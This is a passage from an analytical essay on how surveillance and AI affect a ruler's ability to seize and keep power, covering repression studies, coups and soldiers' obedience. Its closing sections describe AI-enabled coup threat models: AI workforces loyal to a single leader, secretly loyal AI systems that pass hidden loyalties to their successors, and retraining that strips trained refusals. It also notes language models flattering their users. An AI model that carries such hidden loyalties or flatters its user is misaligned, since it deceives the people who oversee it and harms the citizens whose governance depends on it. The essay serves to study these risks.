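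They took 9,267 unrest events between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, counting protests, public demands and threats. They also searched 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found about 28,000 that public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. For each prefecture, a unit that usually contains a city and the surrounding counties, they then estimated

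unrest = *a* × (favourable weather) − *b* × (favourable weather × AI already bought) + other factors

Here *a* measures how strongly favourable weather raises unrest where the stock of police AI is average, and *b* measures how much a larger stock weakens that effect. With every variable in standard deviations, *a* was about 0.92 and *b* about 0.23. The effect of the weather was therefore about a quarter smaller in a prefecture one standard deviation above average in police AI. It was about half as large where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI software made no detectable difference.

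AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. But the estimated effect on local unrest is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from practically no effect to a reduction of about half. Most of that unrest was never going to threaten the Communist Party, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't credit AI with most of China's stability.

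Xu studied what local governments do with better information. His model divides a ruler's opponents into a few radicals, who start protests, and many moderates, who might join them. If the ruler can't tell the two apart, his best option is to keep the moderates content with welfare and public services for everyone. If he can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them. Better surveillance should lead to more political arrests and less generous welfare and public services.

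To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in different counties at different times. Its first phase, which the leading areas completed by 2005, linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted her hometown police, who sent officers to stop her. The next phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves by 2012.

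Counties in areas that finished the first phase early raised security spending by about 4 to 12 percent more than other counties did, while their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so moving money to security can't explain all of it. In counties with the new cameras, the number of known political prisoners nearly doubled relative to counties without them.

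That doubling amounts to roughly 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. Human rights groups compiled the list and must have missed many cases. Still, Xu's theory predicts a small number, because a government that can identify the people who start protests needs to arrest only a few. By 2017 the two groups of counties had converged. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

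Surveillance can make life worse for people living under a usurper even if it does little to lengthen his rule. Some of what autocrats spend on schools and hospitals goes to placating opponents they can't identify. If surveillance identifies those opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on public services.

### Protest and survival in other countries

Frantz and colleagues looked for similar effects across the world's dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of how far each government monitored, censored or shut down social media and the internet. When a dictatorship raised its score by one point, a fairly large change, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Torture and political killings increased alongside digital repression, so governments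 seem to have used digital tools to choose whom to torture or kill.

These rulers had reason to worry about protest. Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests brought down 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, the share brought down by coups dropped to 9 percent, and the share brought down by protests rose to 23 percent.

But the evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weak. On average, 3.7% of dictatorships collapsed each year, and the rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower among the more digitally repressive ones than among the others. This result disappeared under some other statistical methods. When Frantz and colleagues followed individual regimes over time, an increase in digital repression made no clear difference to their chance of collapse. With only 41 collapses in the data, they could easily have missed a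 moderate effect.

Digital technology also helps people to organise, and for a while many observers expected this to matter more than the help it gives governments. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses a model to examine which effect should be stronger. In the model, a government chooses how much effort to put into stopping an opposition group from forming, and the group chooses how much effort to put into organising. New technology makes both easier.

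The result depends on how each side reacts to the other. The government does more to prevent organising when the opposition tries harder, because it has more to gain from prevention, but the opposition tries less when the government does more, because it has less hope of getting started. In the model, better technology therefore leads to more preventive repression and makes it more likely to succeed, even though organising has become easier. Dragu and Lupu did not test any of this on data. They also assume that the government moves early, and their model is little help in understanding an opposition that is already in the streets.

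If prevention works, it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what is happening in a country. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities heard of a planned march, arrested organisers and sent out riot police, and no march took place. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. The United States imposed sanctions over the shootings but only expressed concern about the arrests.

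Andirin and colleagues reason that a government will block any protest it considers likely enough, so the protests that still happen are mostly ones that nobody predicted. They therefore measured prevention by checking whether a security firm's alerts between 2010 and 2019 had warned of protests in advance. When rising export prices gave governments more money, they did more to prevent protests but no more to suppress those that broke out. A ruler with a large income from AI might do the same.

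Counts of arrests and beatings can therefore fall while repression grows. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), which applies a related model to Russia between 2020 and 2025, gives two reasons for this. A regime can hide what it does, and people who are too frightened to protest give it no occasion to repress them openly. The paper also suggests that a regime may arrest harmless people so that the public can't easily read an arrest as a sign that organised activists exist.

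Even mild preventive measures can hurt a movement. Tertytchnaya found that when Russian authorities refused to authorise a protest, the protesters were less able to win public support.

### Where surveillance fails or backfires

The best evidence that surveillance can strengthen an opposition comes from Communist Poland. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski, 2022) used secret police files to compare communities with more and fewer officers watching them. The police presumably sent more officers to restless places, so the study relied on chance differences in which communities received a Catholic priest who was spying for the state. Communities under closer watch committed less sabotage but organised more protests.

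Hager and Krakowski concluded that surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show their real loyalties, because anyone who stayed silent could be taken for an informer. Open protest helped solve the problem Kuran described. Cameras and software may provoke less anger than informers, since people notice them less and don't feel betrayed by a priest or a neighbour. But the Polish result shows that reducing one kind of resistance can leave more of another, and the Chinese studies mainly counted visible resistance.

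Many governments also lack the skill to use the better tools. Frantz and colleagues found that countries such as Eritrea and Tajikistan repressed more online than their technical capacity would suggest, because they relied on crude methods such as shutting down the internet. A shutdown harms everyone and prevents the government from seeing what people are writing. Navid Hassanpour argued in 2014 that Egypt's shutdown in January 2011 spread the protests because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves.

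Such governments can buy surveillance technology from abroad. Huawei had supplied it to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes by 2019, and Israeli companies had sold spying software to several others. A usurper in a country that builds leading AI systems would have the expertise at home, provided the engineers kept working for him.

### What newer AI could change

All the measured effects come from older technology. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition that police bought up to 2019, Xu studied databases and street cameras up to 2017, and Frantz and colleagues studied mostly filtering and shutdowns over the same years. These systems could show the police where a person had been and whether she had typed a forbidden word. Language models can also interpret messages that avoid every forbidden word, across millions of conversations at once.

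The biggest difference may be in how police deal with false alarms. Imagine a country of 50 million adults, 5,000 of whom are organising against the ruler, and a system that classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would flag 4,950 of the organisers, along with about 500,000 people who had done nothing. If an officer needed a week to investigate each case, clearing the list would keep about 10,000 officers busy for a year. If the police instead arrested everyone on it, nearly all the prisoners would be innocent, and people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey.

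A language model could instead check each flagged person's messages. If it were also right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, the list would shrink to about 4,900 organisers and 5,000 others. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone who looked suspicious to one system would often look suspicious to the other. But unlike the Stasi, the ruler could repeat such checks cheaply.

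AI could also do part of the informer's job. A program posing as a dissident could join thousands of private chat groups, and suspicion of this might stop people from confiding in anyone they hadn't met. This is conjecture, unlike the Chinese results. Opponents would have AI tools too, unless the ruler controlled access to them. They could also still meet in person without their phones. Leipzig's demonstrations grew out of weekly prayers at a church, where people could see who had come.

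### Advisers that flatter

A ruler who collected everyone's messages would still need a person or an AI to interpret them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI advisers to the ministers of imperial China, who controlled what the emperor read. In the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, nobody at court dared to contradict him, and he soon forced the emperor to kill himself.

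AI developers commonly train language models on human ratings of the models' answers. If the raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, the training produces a model that agrees with its user. Niu cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models endorsed false statements because the user seemed to believe them. A president who asked such a model whether the public accepted his rule might get the same flattering answer that Ceauşescu would have got from his officials.

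Niu's argument rests mainly on the analogy, and the models in those studies are now several generations old. Niu also reports that more capable and digitised states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, and suggests that their administrations contain failures before outsiders can see them. But the figures would be the same if those states just had fewer failures.

An AI adviser could also have advantages for the ruler over a minister. It has no family to protect and no post to lose. The ruler can ask it the same question anonymously, or in words that suggest he wants the opposite answer, and compare the replies. He could never have tested his ministers like that. But he would have to want the truth, and the people who maintained the system would have to feel safe giving it to him. If he punished engineers when their models' answers contained bad news, they would soon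 train the models to give false answers that pleased him.

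## Dependence on soldiers, police and officials

Even if a ruler knows exactly who his opponents are, he still needs people to arrest them. Those people are usually a greater danger to him than the opponents, because they have weapons and access to him, and he can't govern without them.

### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik listed 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power irregularly between 1946 and 2008, meaning that they neither died naturally nor left through a regular procedure such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

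| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, although the insiders were not always soldiers. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 with the help of other party leaders. The figures show who brings dictators down, not how often dictators fall. They also stop in 2008, and protests have caused a larger share of regime collapses this century than before.

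Svolik explains the pattern by two problems. Every dictator has to control the people he excludes from power, and he has to share power with the allies who help him do it. Sharing is hard because no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies' only real protection is their threat to overthrow him. But they could be killed if a rebellion fails, so they may let him take a little more power than they agreed to. If they let him do this several times, he may become too strong for them to remove.

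Few dictators get that far, but those who do rarely fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. Some rulers therefore escaped the threat from their closest allies long before AI. Frantz and Ezrow (2011) explain in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that members of a junta command troops and belong to an organisation in which they can plot together, while a personal dictator picks allies who have no such organisation and who compete for his favour. He still needs soldiers and police, and people to command them.

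### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to defeat his enemies, at home or abroad. But an army strong enough to defeat them is also strong enough to defeat his bodyguards, so his generals may overthrow him. If he keeps the army weak to prevent this, his enemies may overthrow him instead. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma.

In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Svolik argues that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but don't have enough people or equipment to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands. Only soldiers can do that, and they know it. The weapons and privileges that let soldiers save the ruler also let them threaten him. How far they exploit this depends on how badly he needs them.

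Tunisia's presidents seldom needed soldiers against their own people, so they kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help, and President Ben Ali fled. Cuban governments in the 1930s, by contrast, could not keep order without the army. Everyone knew that the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, could stage a coup, so he didn't need to stage one when President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. Batista got Congress to impeach Gómez instead.

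Svolik expects open coups mostly between these extremes, where the ruler needs the army but thinks he can still defy it. Each side tests the other, and either may go too far. In 1998 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, then popular, forced one army chief to resign. A year later he tried to dismiss the next, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf overthrew him. Sharif had won an election, so dictators aren't the only rulers who face this danger. In *Contracting on Violence* (2013), Svolik argues that it arises wherever a government faces mass, organised and possibly violent opposition that only the army can defeat.

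McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think that this reasoning leaves something out. A general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies. The stronger they are, the less the prize is worth. In their model, a general does better to stage a coup only if

*p* × *w* − *c* > *w* × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, and *w* is the chance that his army then defeats the outside threat. *c* is what he loses by attempting a coup, and *b* is the value of his position under the present ruler, both as fractions of the value of ruling.

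If the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined strength, a coup succeeds 80 percent of the time. At those odds, if the general's present position is worth half as much as ruling, and staging a coup loses him a fifth of what ruling is worth, his choice depends on the outside threat.

| Strength of the threat (army = 4) | Chance the army defeats it | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Better choice |
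|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.40 | Coup |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | No difference |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | Loyalty |
| 12 | 25% | 0.00 | 0.13 | Loyalty |

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups happen because generals usually know more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who knew how large the threat was could always give his generals slightly less than they would need to make a coup worthwhile. The army would stay loyal, though it might be too weak to win a war. But if he arms his generals for a great war and they can see that the enemy is feeble, they have both the means and the motive to turn on him. On this account, a usurper whose AI gave him better intelligence than his generals had would be safer from them.

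But the model assumes that the general loses everything if the outside enemy wins. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their commanders can betray a ruler just by failing to defend him. Egypt's generals did this in 2011, when they let Hosni Mubarak fall and kept their budget and businesses. In Paine's account, a competent army will reliably defend a ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite. Officers serving a usurper in an established state could expect their army to outlast him, so they would have little reason to fight for him to the end.

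Regimes that began as rebel armies have an advantage here. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders during a long war, and that both sides end the war trusting each other to share power. Someone who seized a country in a few days would have no such history with his generals.

### Coup-proofing and its price

Rulers try to protect themselves from their own armies by setting up rival forces, promoting relatives and loyalists, and purging officers they distrust. These measures, known as coup-proofing, make it hard to tell how safe a ruler is. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) compares France with Syria, neither of which at the time had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. Strong civic organisations and a government that people accepted made a coup very unlikely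 in France, while the Assad family was preventing coups in Syria with patronage, rival forces and officers from its own Alawite sect.

Belkin and Schofer measure a country's underlying risk of a coup by the strength of its civil society, the legitimacy of its regime and its history of coups. A person who seized power in a country like France would make all three worse. He would then need protection against coups, which his elected predecessors could do without.

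Rulers can protect themselves from coups, up to a point, by creating rival forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force that takes no orders from the army. Plotters in the army then have to reckon with these forces. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes data she collected on them in 110 countries over fifty years. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have them. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she studied sixteen coup attempts closely and found that rival forces matter mainly because some of their members have a reason to resist. A new military government might well disband their force.

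However, soldiers resent competitors. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found that creating a rival force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year, especially if the force was a militia or an intelligence service. She can't rule out that rulers create these forces because they already expect a coup. If a rival force halved the chance that a coup would succeed but doubled the number of attempts, the ruler would be no safer. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by rival forces' ability to prevent coups.

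Purges are riskier still, because an officer about to lose his command has a reason to use it against the ruler first. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, therefore expected rulers to purge officers when the officers are least able to retaliate, rather than when rulers fear them most.

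Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success now, but the officers expect that chance to recover to 40 percent later. The ruler can purge enough of them to bring the later chance down to 20 percent, and the rest still gain nothing by striking now. If the chance were already 40 percent and the officers expected no improvement, even a small purge would give them a reason to strike.

Sudduth tested the idea on 438 rulers in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. Those who took power by coup were unusually safe from another coup for about three years, even though coup leaders tend not to last. They were also more likely than other rulers to purge officers during roughly their first six years. A successful coup seems to leave potential rivals temporarily unable to organise. An AI-enabled coup might do the same, and the new ruler would have good reason to purge the army before rivals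 could organise again.

These methods of preventing coups also make the army worse at fighting. Officers who can't talk to other units can't plot or plan a battle with them. Saddam Hussein even executed generals who had won battles, because their popularity made them dangerous. Powell (2017) cites several studies that found fewer coups where rulers used such methods, and others that found weaker armies.

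Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and argues that regimes under serious threat of a coup waste much of their military strength. The damage can be reversed, as it was in Iraq late in the war with Iran, when Saddam came to see the threats he faced differently and changed how his army promoted, trained and commanded its soldiers. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* credits these changes with a marked improvement on the battlefield. After the war the army became ineffective again, as its defeats in 1991 and 2003 showed. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a grave outside threat makes a strong army safer for the ruler. But they doubt that rulers gain anything by choosing incompetent officers, since they could get the same protection by giving good officers fewer resources.

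More money doesn't reliably buy better protection either. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models a security chief who decides how much of his budget to spend on security and how much to steal. If the ruler falls, the chief loses any wealth he hasn't moved out of reach, for instance abroad. When all his wealth depends on the ruler, he spends half the budget on security. Even with the largest budget and the most capable service the model allows, he spends only three-eighths if a fifth of his wealth is safe, and nothing if half of it is. The Stasi was similarly unreliable despite its size. On 8 October 1989, Erich Honecker and his security minister ordered mass arrests across East Germany, and the local Stasi offices ignored the orders.

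### Coups as coordination

Officers who are thinking of turning on a ruler have to guess what other officers will do. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that these guesses decide whether a coup succeeds. He compiled a list of coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and did hundreds of hours of interviews for a close study of seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh argues that each officer wants to do what the others are doing, and he rejects the familiar views that the stronger side wins a coup, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

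Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their own politics had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to end up on the winning side and to protect their soldiers. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. This explains why plotters head for the radio station and why generals succeed more often than captains. It also explains why coups kill few people, since officers told Singh that they wouldn't sacrifice their men to a lost cause (*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge).

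The same logic can save a government. In August 1991, the hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than the resistance led by Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his military uniform to oppose a coup. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that this broadcast defeated the coup.

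Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh dismisses belief too quickly. In July 1944, both the officers who tried to kill Hitler and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards supporting a group of rebels until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In both cases, officers may have revered the leader themselves or only expected that their colleagues did. Either way, a usurper without such standing would need another way to convince officers that their colleagues would follow him.

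Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder for Singh to explain. The plotters took over a major television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Plotters who used AI to block the networks or fake a president's surrender might do better, though nobody has tried this in a coup on that scale.

Civilian officials can make the same kind of guess about a new government. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp used a brigade of soldiers to take Berlin with hardly a shot fired. Most senior civil servants then refused his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within five days.

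### When soldiers refuse to fire

Soldiers obey more often than the famous refusals suggest. *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), by Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer, examines forty mass protests against autocrats. The army repressed the protesters in nearly half of them. Its next most common response was to side with the opposition, and it staged a coup in only six cases. When the army changed sides, the leader usually fell and democracy often followed, whereas a coup generally led to a new dictator.

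Soldiers who refuse orders to attack a crowd often have ties to it, so rulers look for troops who have none. Most of the protesters in Bahrain in 2011 were Shia. The monarchy had recruited many of its security forces from Sunni communities abroad, and it also called in troops from Saudi Arabia. But ties to the crowd don't always stop an army. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Communist Party imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers and opened fire.

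Soldiers' doubt about whether the ruler will survive can matter more. Romania's army obeyed Nicolae Ceauşescu when the unrest began in December 1989, and stopped using force only after protests had spread across the country. A soldier who thinks the ruler will fall has to consider what the next government will do to those who fired on protesters.

These motives can be put into one inequality. A soldier obeys an order to fire if

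*s* × *D* > *M* + (1 − *s*) × *P*

Here *s* is the chance that the ruler survives, and *D* is the punishment for disobeying him if he does. *M* is the guilt and loss of standing with family and neighbours that the soldier would suffer for shooting these particular people. *P* is the extra punishment he can expect for this shooting if the ruler falls.

Suppose that *D* is 100, *M* is 10 and *P* is 20. The soldier fires if he thinks the ruler has more than a 25 percent chance of surviving. A local conscript for whom *M* is 60 fires only if he puts that chance above 67 percent. *P* is zero for a veteran who has already killed so many protesters that obeying one more order can't add to his sentence. If his *M* is 10, he keeps firing until he thinks the ruler's chance has dropped below 10 percent. The threat of trials can therefore restrain soldiers who haven't yet killed anyone, but it gives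 the guilty a reason to go on, unless the opposition can offer them a pardon they believe in.

When one unit refuses to obey a ruler, his chance of survival falls, which makes other units more likely to refuse. A usurper would face this danger for as long as he needed human soldiers, however good his AI was at planning.

### Syria and Iran

The Syrian army fought for Bashar al-Assad for thirteen years and then collapsed in eleven days. When the war began in 2011, Svolik expected the army's Alawite officers to fight hard for the regime, because they might fear that all Alawites would fall with it. Many did fight hard, while tens of thousands of mostly Sunni soldiers deserted. On 27 November 2024, rebels attacked from the north-west and took Aleppo within days. Soldiers abandoned their posts, and some threw away their uniforms. On 8 December the rebels entered Damascus almost unopposed, and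 Assad fled to Russia.

Assad's soldiers had come to think he was less likely to win. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and Iran sent little help. Each time a city fell quickly, the next garrison had more reason to think the war was lost and not to fight. Ordinary soldiers earned a few tens of dollars a month, and a 50 percent pay rise that Assad announced on 4 December came too late. The rebels also promised safety to soldiers who laid down their weapons. Reluctance to shoot civilians explains little here, because the soldiers were facing armed rebels.

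The Alawites had good reason to fear defeat. In March 2025, fighters aligned with the new government killed many hundreds of Alawite civilians on Syria's coast. But this fear makes soldiers fight only while they think they can avoid defeat. Assad's coup-proofing had worked, since no officer had overthrown him or his father in 54 years. But the army betrayed him in the other way Paine describes, by not defending him.

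Iran's rulers came to power after a refusal of this kind. On 11 February 1979 the Shah's generals declared the army neutral, and his government fell the same day. The new regime distrusted the army and created the Revolutionary Guards as a rival. It also set up the Basij, a volunteer militia that the Guards now control. The Basij recruits heavily among the regime's supporters, and the Guards own large businesses that they would probably lose under another government.

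These forces have repeatedly obeyed orders to attack protesters, including in 2009, 2019 and 2022. In January 2026 they killed thousands of people during nationwide protests. The government put the death toll at more than 3,000, and human rights groups counted many more. The inequality suggests why they keep obeying. Their members come from families that support the regime, which makes it easier for them to shoot its opponents. Many have taken part in earlier killings, and no opposition group is strong enough to guarantee them a pardon.

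The killing of Ali Khamenei in the airstrikes of February 2026 gave Iran's security forces a much stronger reason to doubt the regime's future, but they still held together well enough to keep it in power. Generals now sit on the council that dominates decisions, so the commanders who protected the regime through the war seem to have gained much of the power the supreme leader once held.

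## Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

Iran's generals gained power because the regime had nobody else to protect it. A ruler whose machines could do the work of generals and soldiers would not have to give them power. La Boétie's tyrant had to borrow eyes and hands from his subjects, so a ruler who could use machines instead would lose little if his subjects refused to serve. AI might therefore remove the limit on coercive rule that La Boétie, Hume and Arendt all relied on.

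In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits on how inhumane they will be. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. His main fear about such weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could command the whole force without anyone else's cooperation.

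Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which supplies American defence agencies. He thinks democracies may need AI weapons against foreign enemies, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse them.

### How AI could replace a usurper's helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the argument in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They describe three ways such AI would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

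One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president who wants to cancel an election today has to rely on officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems had replaced them, he would need only systems that put his orders first. He could press for such systems openly, arguing that he is the lawful commander. The designers might also not decide what a system should do when his orders conflict with the law, especially if the threat of war rushed them. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

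An AI system could also appear to serve the state while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one secretly loyal generation could pass its loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still crude and easy to discover, but expected this to change.

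The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. It could help them plan, persuade or develop weapons even if the army were still entirely human. It would also help them plant hidden loyalties that nobody else had the skill to find.

What happens after the coup matters more for how long seized power lasts. Forethought argues that a new ruler could break strikes by replacing the strikers with AI, and could later replace even his closest allies. In Svolik's count, insiders brought down 68 percent of the dictators who lost power irregularly. If a ruler had no insiders left and nothing else changed, his yearly risk of losing power irregularly would drop by about two-thirds. Uprisings would also become less dangerous, since they usually succeed when soldiers stand aside. Forethought suggests he might stay in power indefinitely, but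 this would require the machines to be more dependable than the people they replaced.

The inequality for a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd compares the punishment for disobeying with his guilt and the risk of a later trial if he fires. For a machine with no goals of its own, all three are zero, so the inequality can't predict whether it would fire. The ruler's chance of survival wouldn't matter either, so AI soldiers would have no reason to desert a ruler who seemed to be losing, as Assad's soldiers did. Whether they fired would depend on their training, and therefore on whoever controlled it.

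### Training AI to refuse

Developers could use that control to make AI systems refuse to cooperate, as La Boétie urged the subjects of tyrants to do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that Anthropic tries to give its AI model, Claude, and which the company uses in training. Because AI could replace the people whose cooperation usurpers have always needed, they want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires. Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

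In flagrant cases, Claude's constitution absolutely forbids it from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its army or its economy, whatever arguments they offer. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

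The absolute rule requires Claude only to withhold its own help, not to stop a coup. This limits the harm Claude could do by misjudging a situation, but a usurper with another AI system could use that instead.

Forethought had already recommended that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Later in 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons. For example, a court might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban their use inside the United States.

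AI wouldn't have to refuse every harmful order to refuse as reliably as people do, since armies often obey orders to repress protesters. An AI also has no family to threaten and no bank account to receive bribes. But a coup consists of many small tasks, most of which look innocent on their own. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude could contribute to a disaster without knowing it. Forethought proposes keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns across many sessions, which works only if the reviewers aren't part of the plot.

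It is also unclear what an AI system should do when a president and a court each claim to have the law on their side. Human officers have often justified coups as a defence of the constitution, so an army that chooses whom to obey isn't obviously safer than one that follows orders. If AI systems made that choice, much of the power would pass to whoever taught them what counts as legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that a team in San Francisco chose Claude's values for users in dozens of countries, and that no public body authorised this.

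The most serious weakness of relying on AI systems to refuse orders is how easily someone could remove the refusal. A general whose soldiers won't shoot has to find other soldiers, but someone who controls an AI system's training can change it once and install the new version everywhere. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some, such as contract terms, need another party's consent to change, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

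That argument gives reasonable grounds to expect safeguards to prevent some coups, but much weaker grounds to expect them to bring down a usurper who has already won. By then he could ignore the contracts and would have time to retrain the machines. Human refusal has protected people both during coups and afterwards, since soldiers can turn against a ruler decades after he took power.

### Dependence on developers and officials

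AI refusal also protects nobody if the models the army uses won't refuse. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Abiri, Anthropic told *TIME* that the models it supplies to the US military wouldn't necessarily have the same constitution. The comparison between Claude and a soldier may therefore not apply to the version the military uses.

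A dispute in early 2026 suggests that the US military had come to depend on a private company's AI model. As Abiri recounts it, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by naming Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic sued. Despite a government-wide ban, the military still used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during its strikes on Iran, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

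The government was thus relying on a supplier it had just banned, and the dispute didn't interrupt its access to software it already had. Helping human commanders identify targets apparently crossed neither of Anthropic's two limits, so the dispute didn't test whether a developer could withdraw its AI from an army determined to keep it. Abiri concludes that only public institutions, not a company's constitution or contracts, can restrain a state.

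A usurper would have more power over a developer than the Pentagon had, since he could ignore the courts and seize the company. He would still need people who could repair its models, protect them from hackers and train new ones. A model he left unchanged would keep working for a while, but his enemies would be improving theirs.

A president who replaced his generals with AI would face the guardianship dilemma again, because he would have to trust the engineers who trained it. They could give the AI hidden loyalties. Forethought discusses these mainly as a way to carry out a coup, but they threaten anyone in power, including someone who has just seized it. A company executive who seized power might trust his machines, but Amodei points out that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

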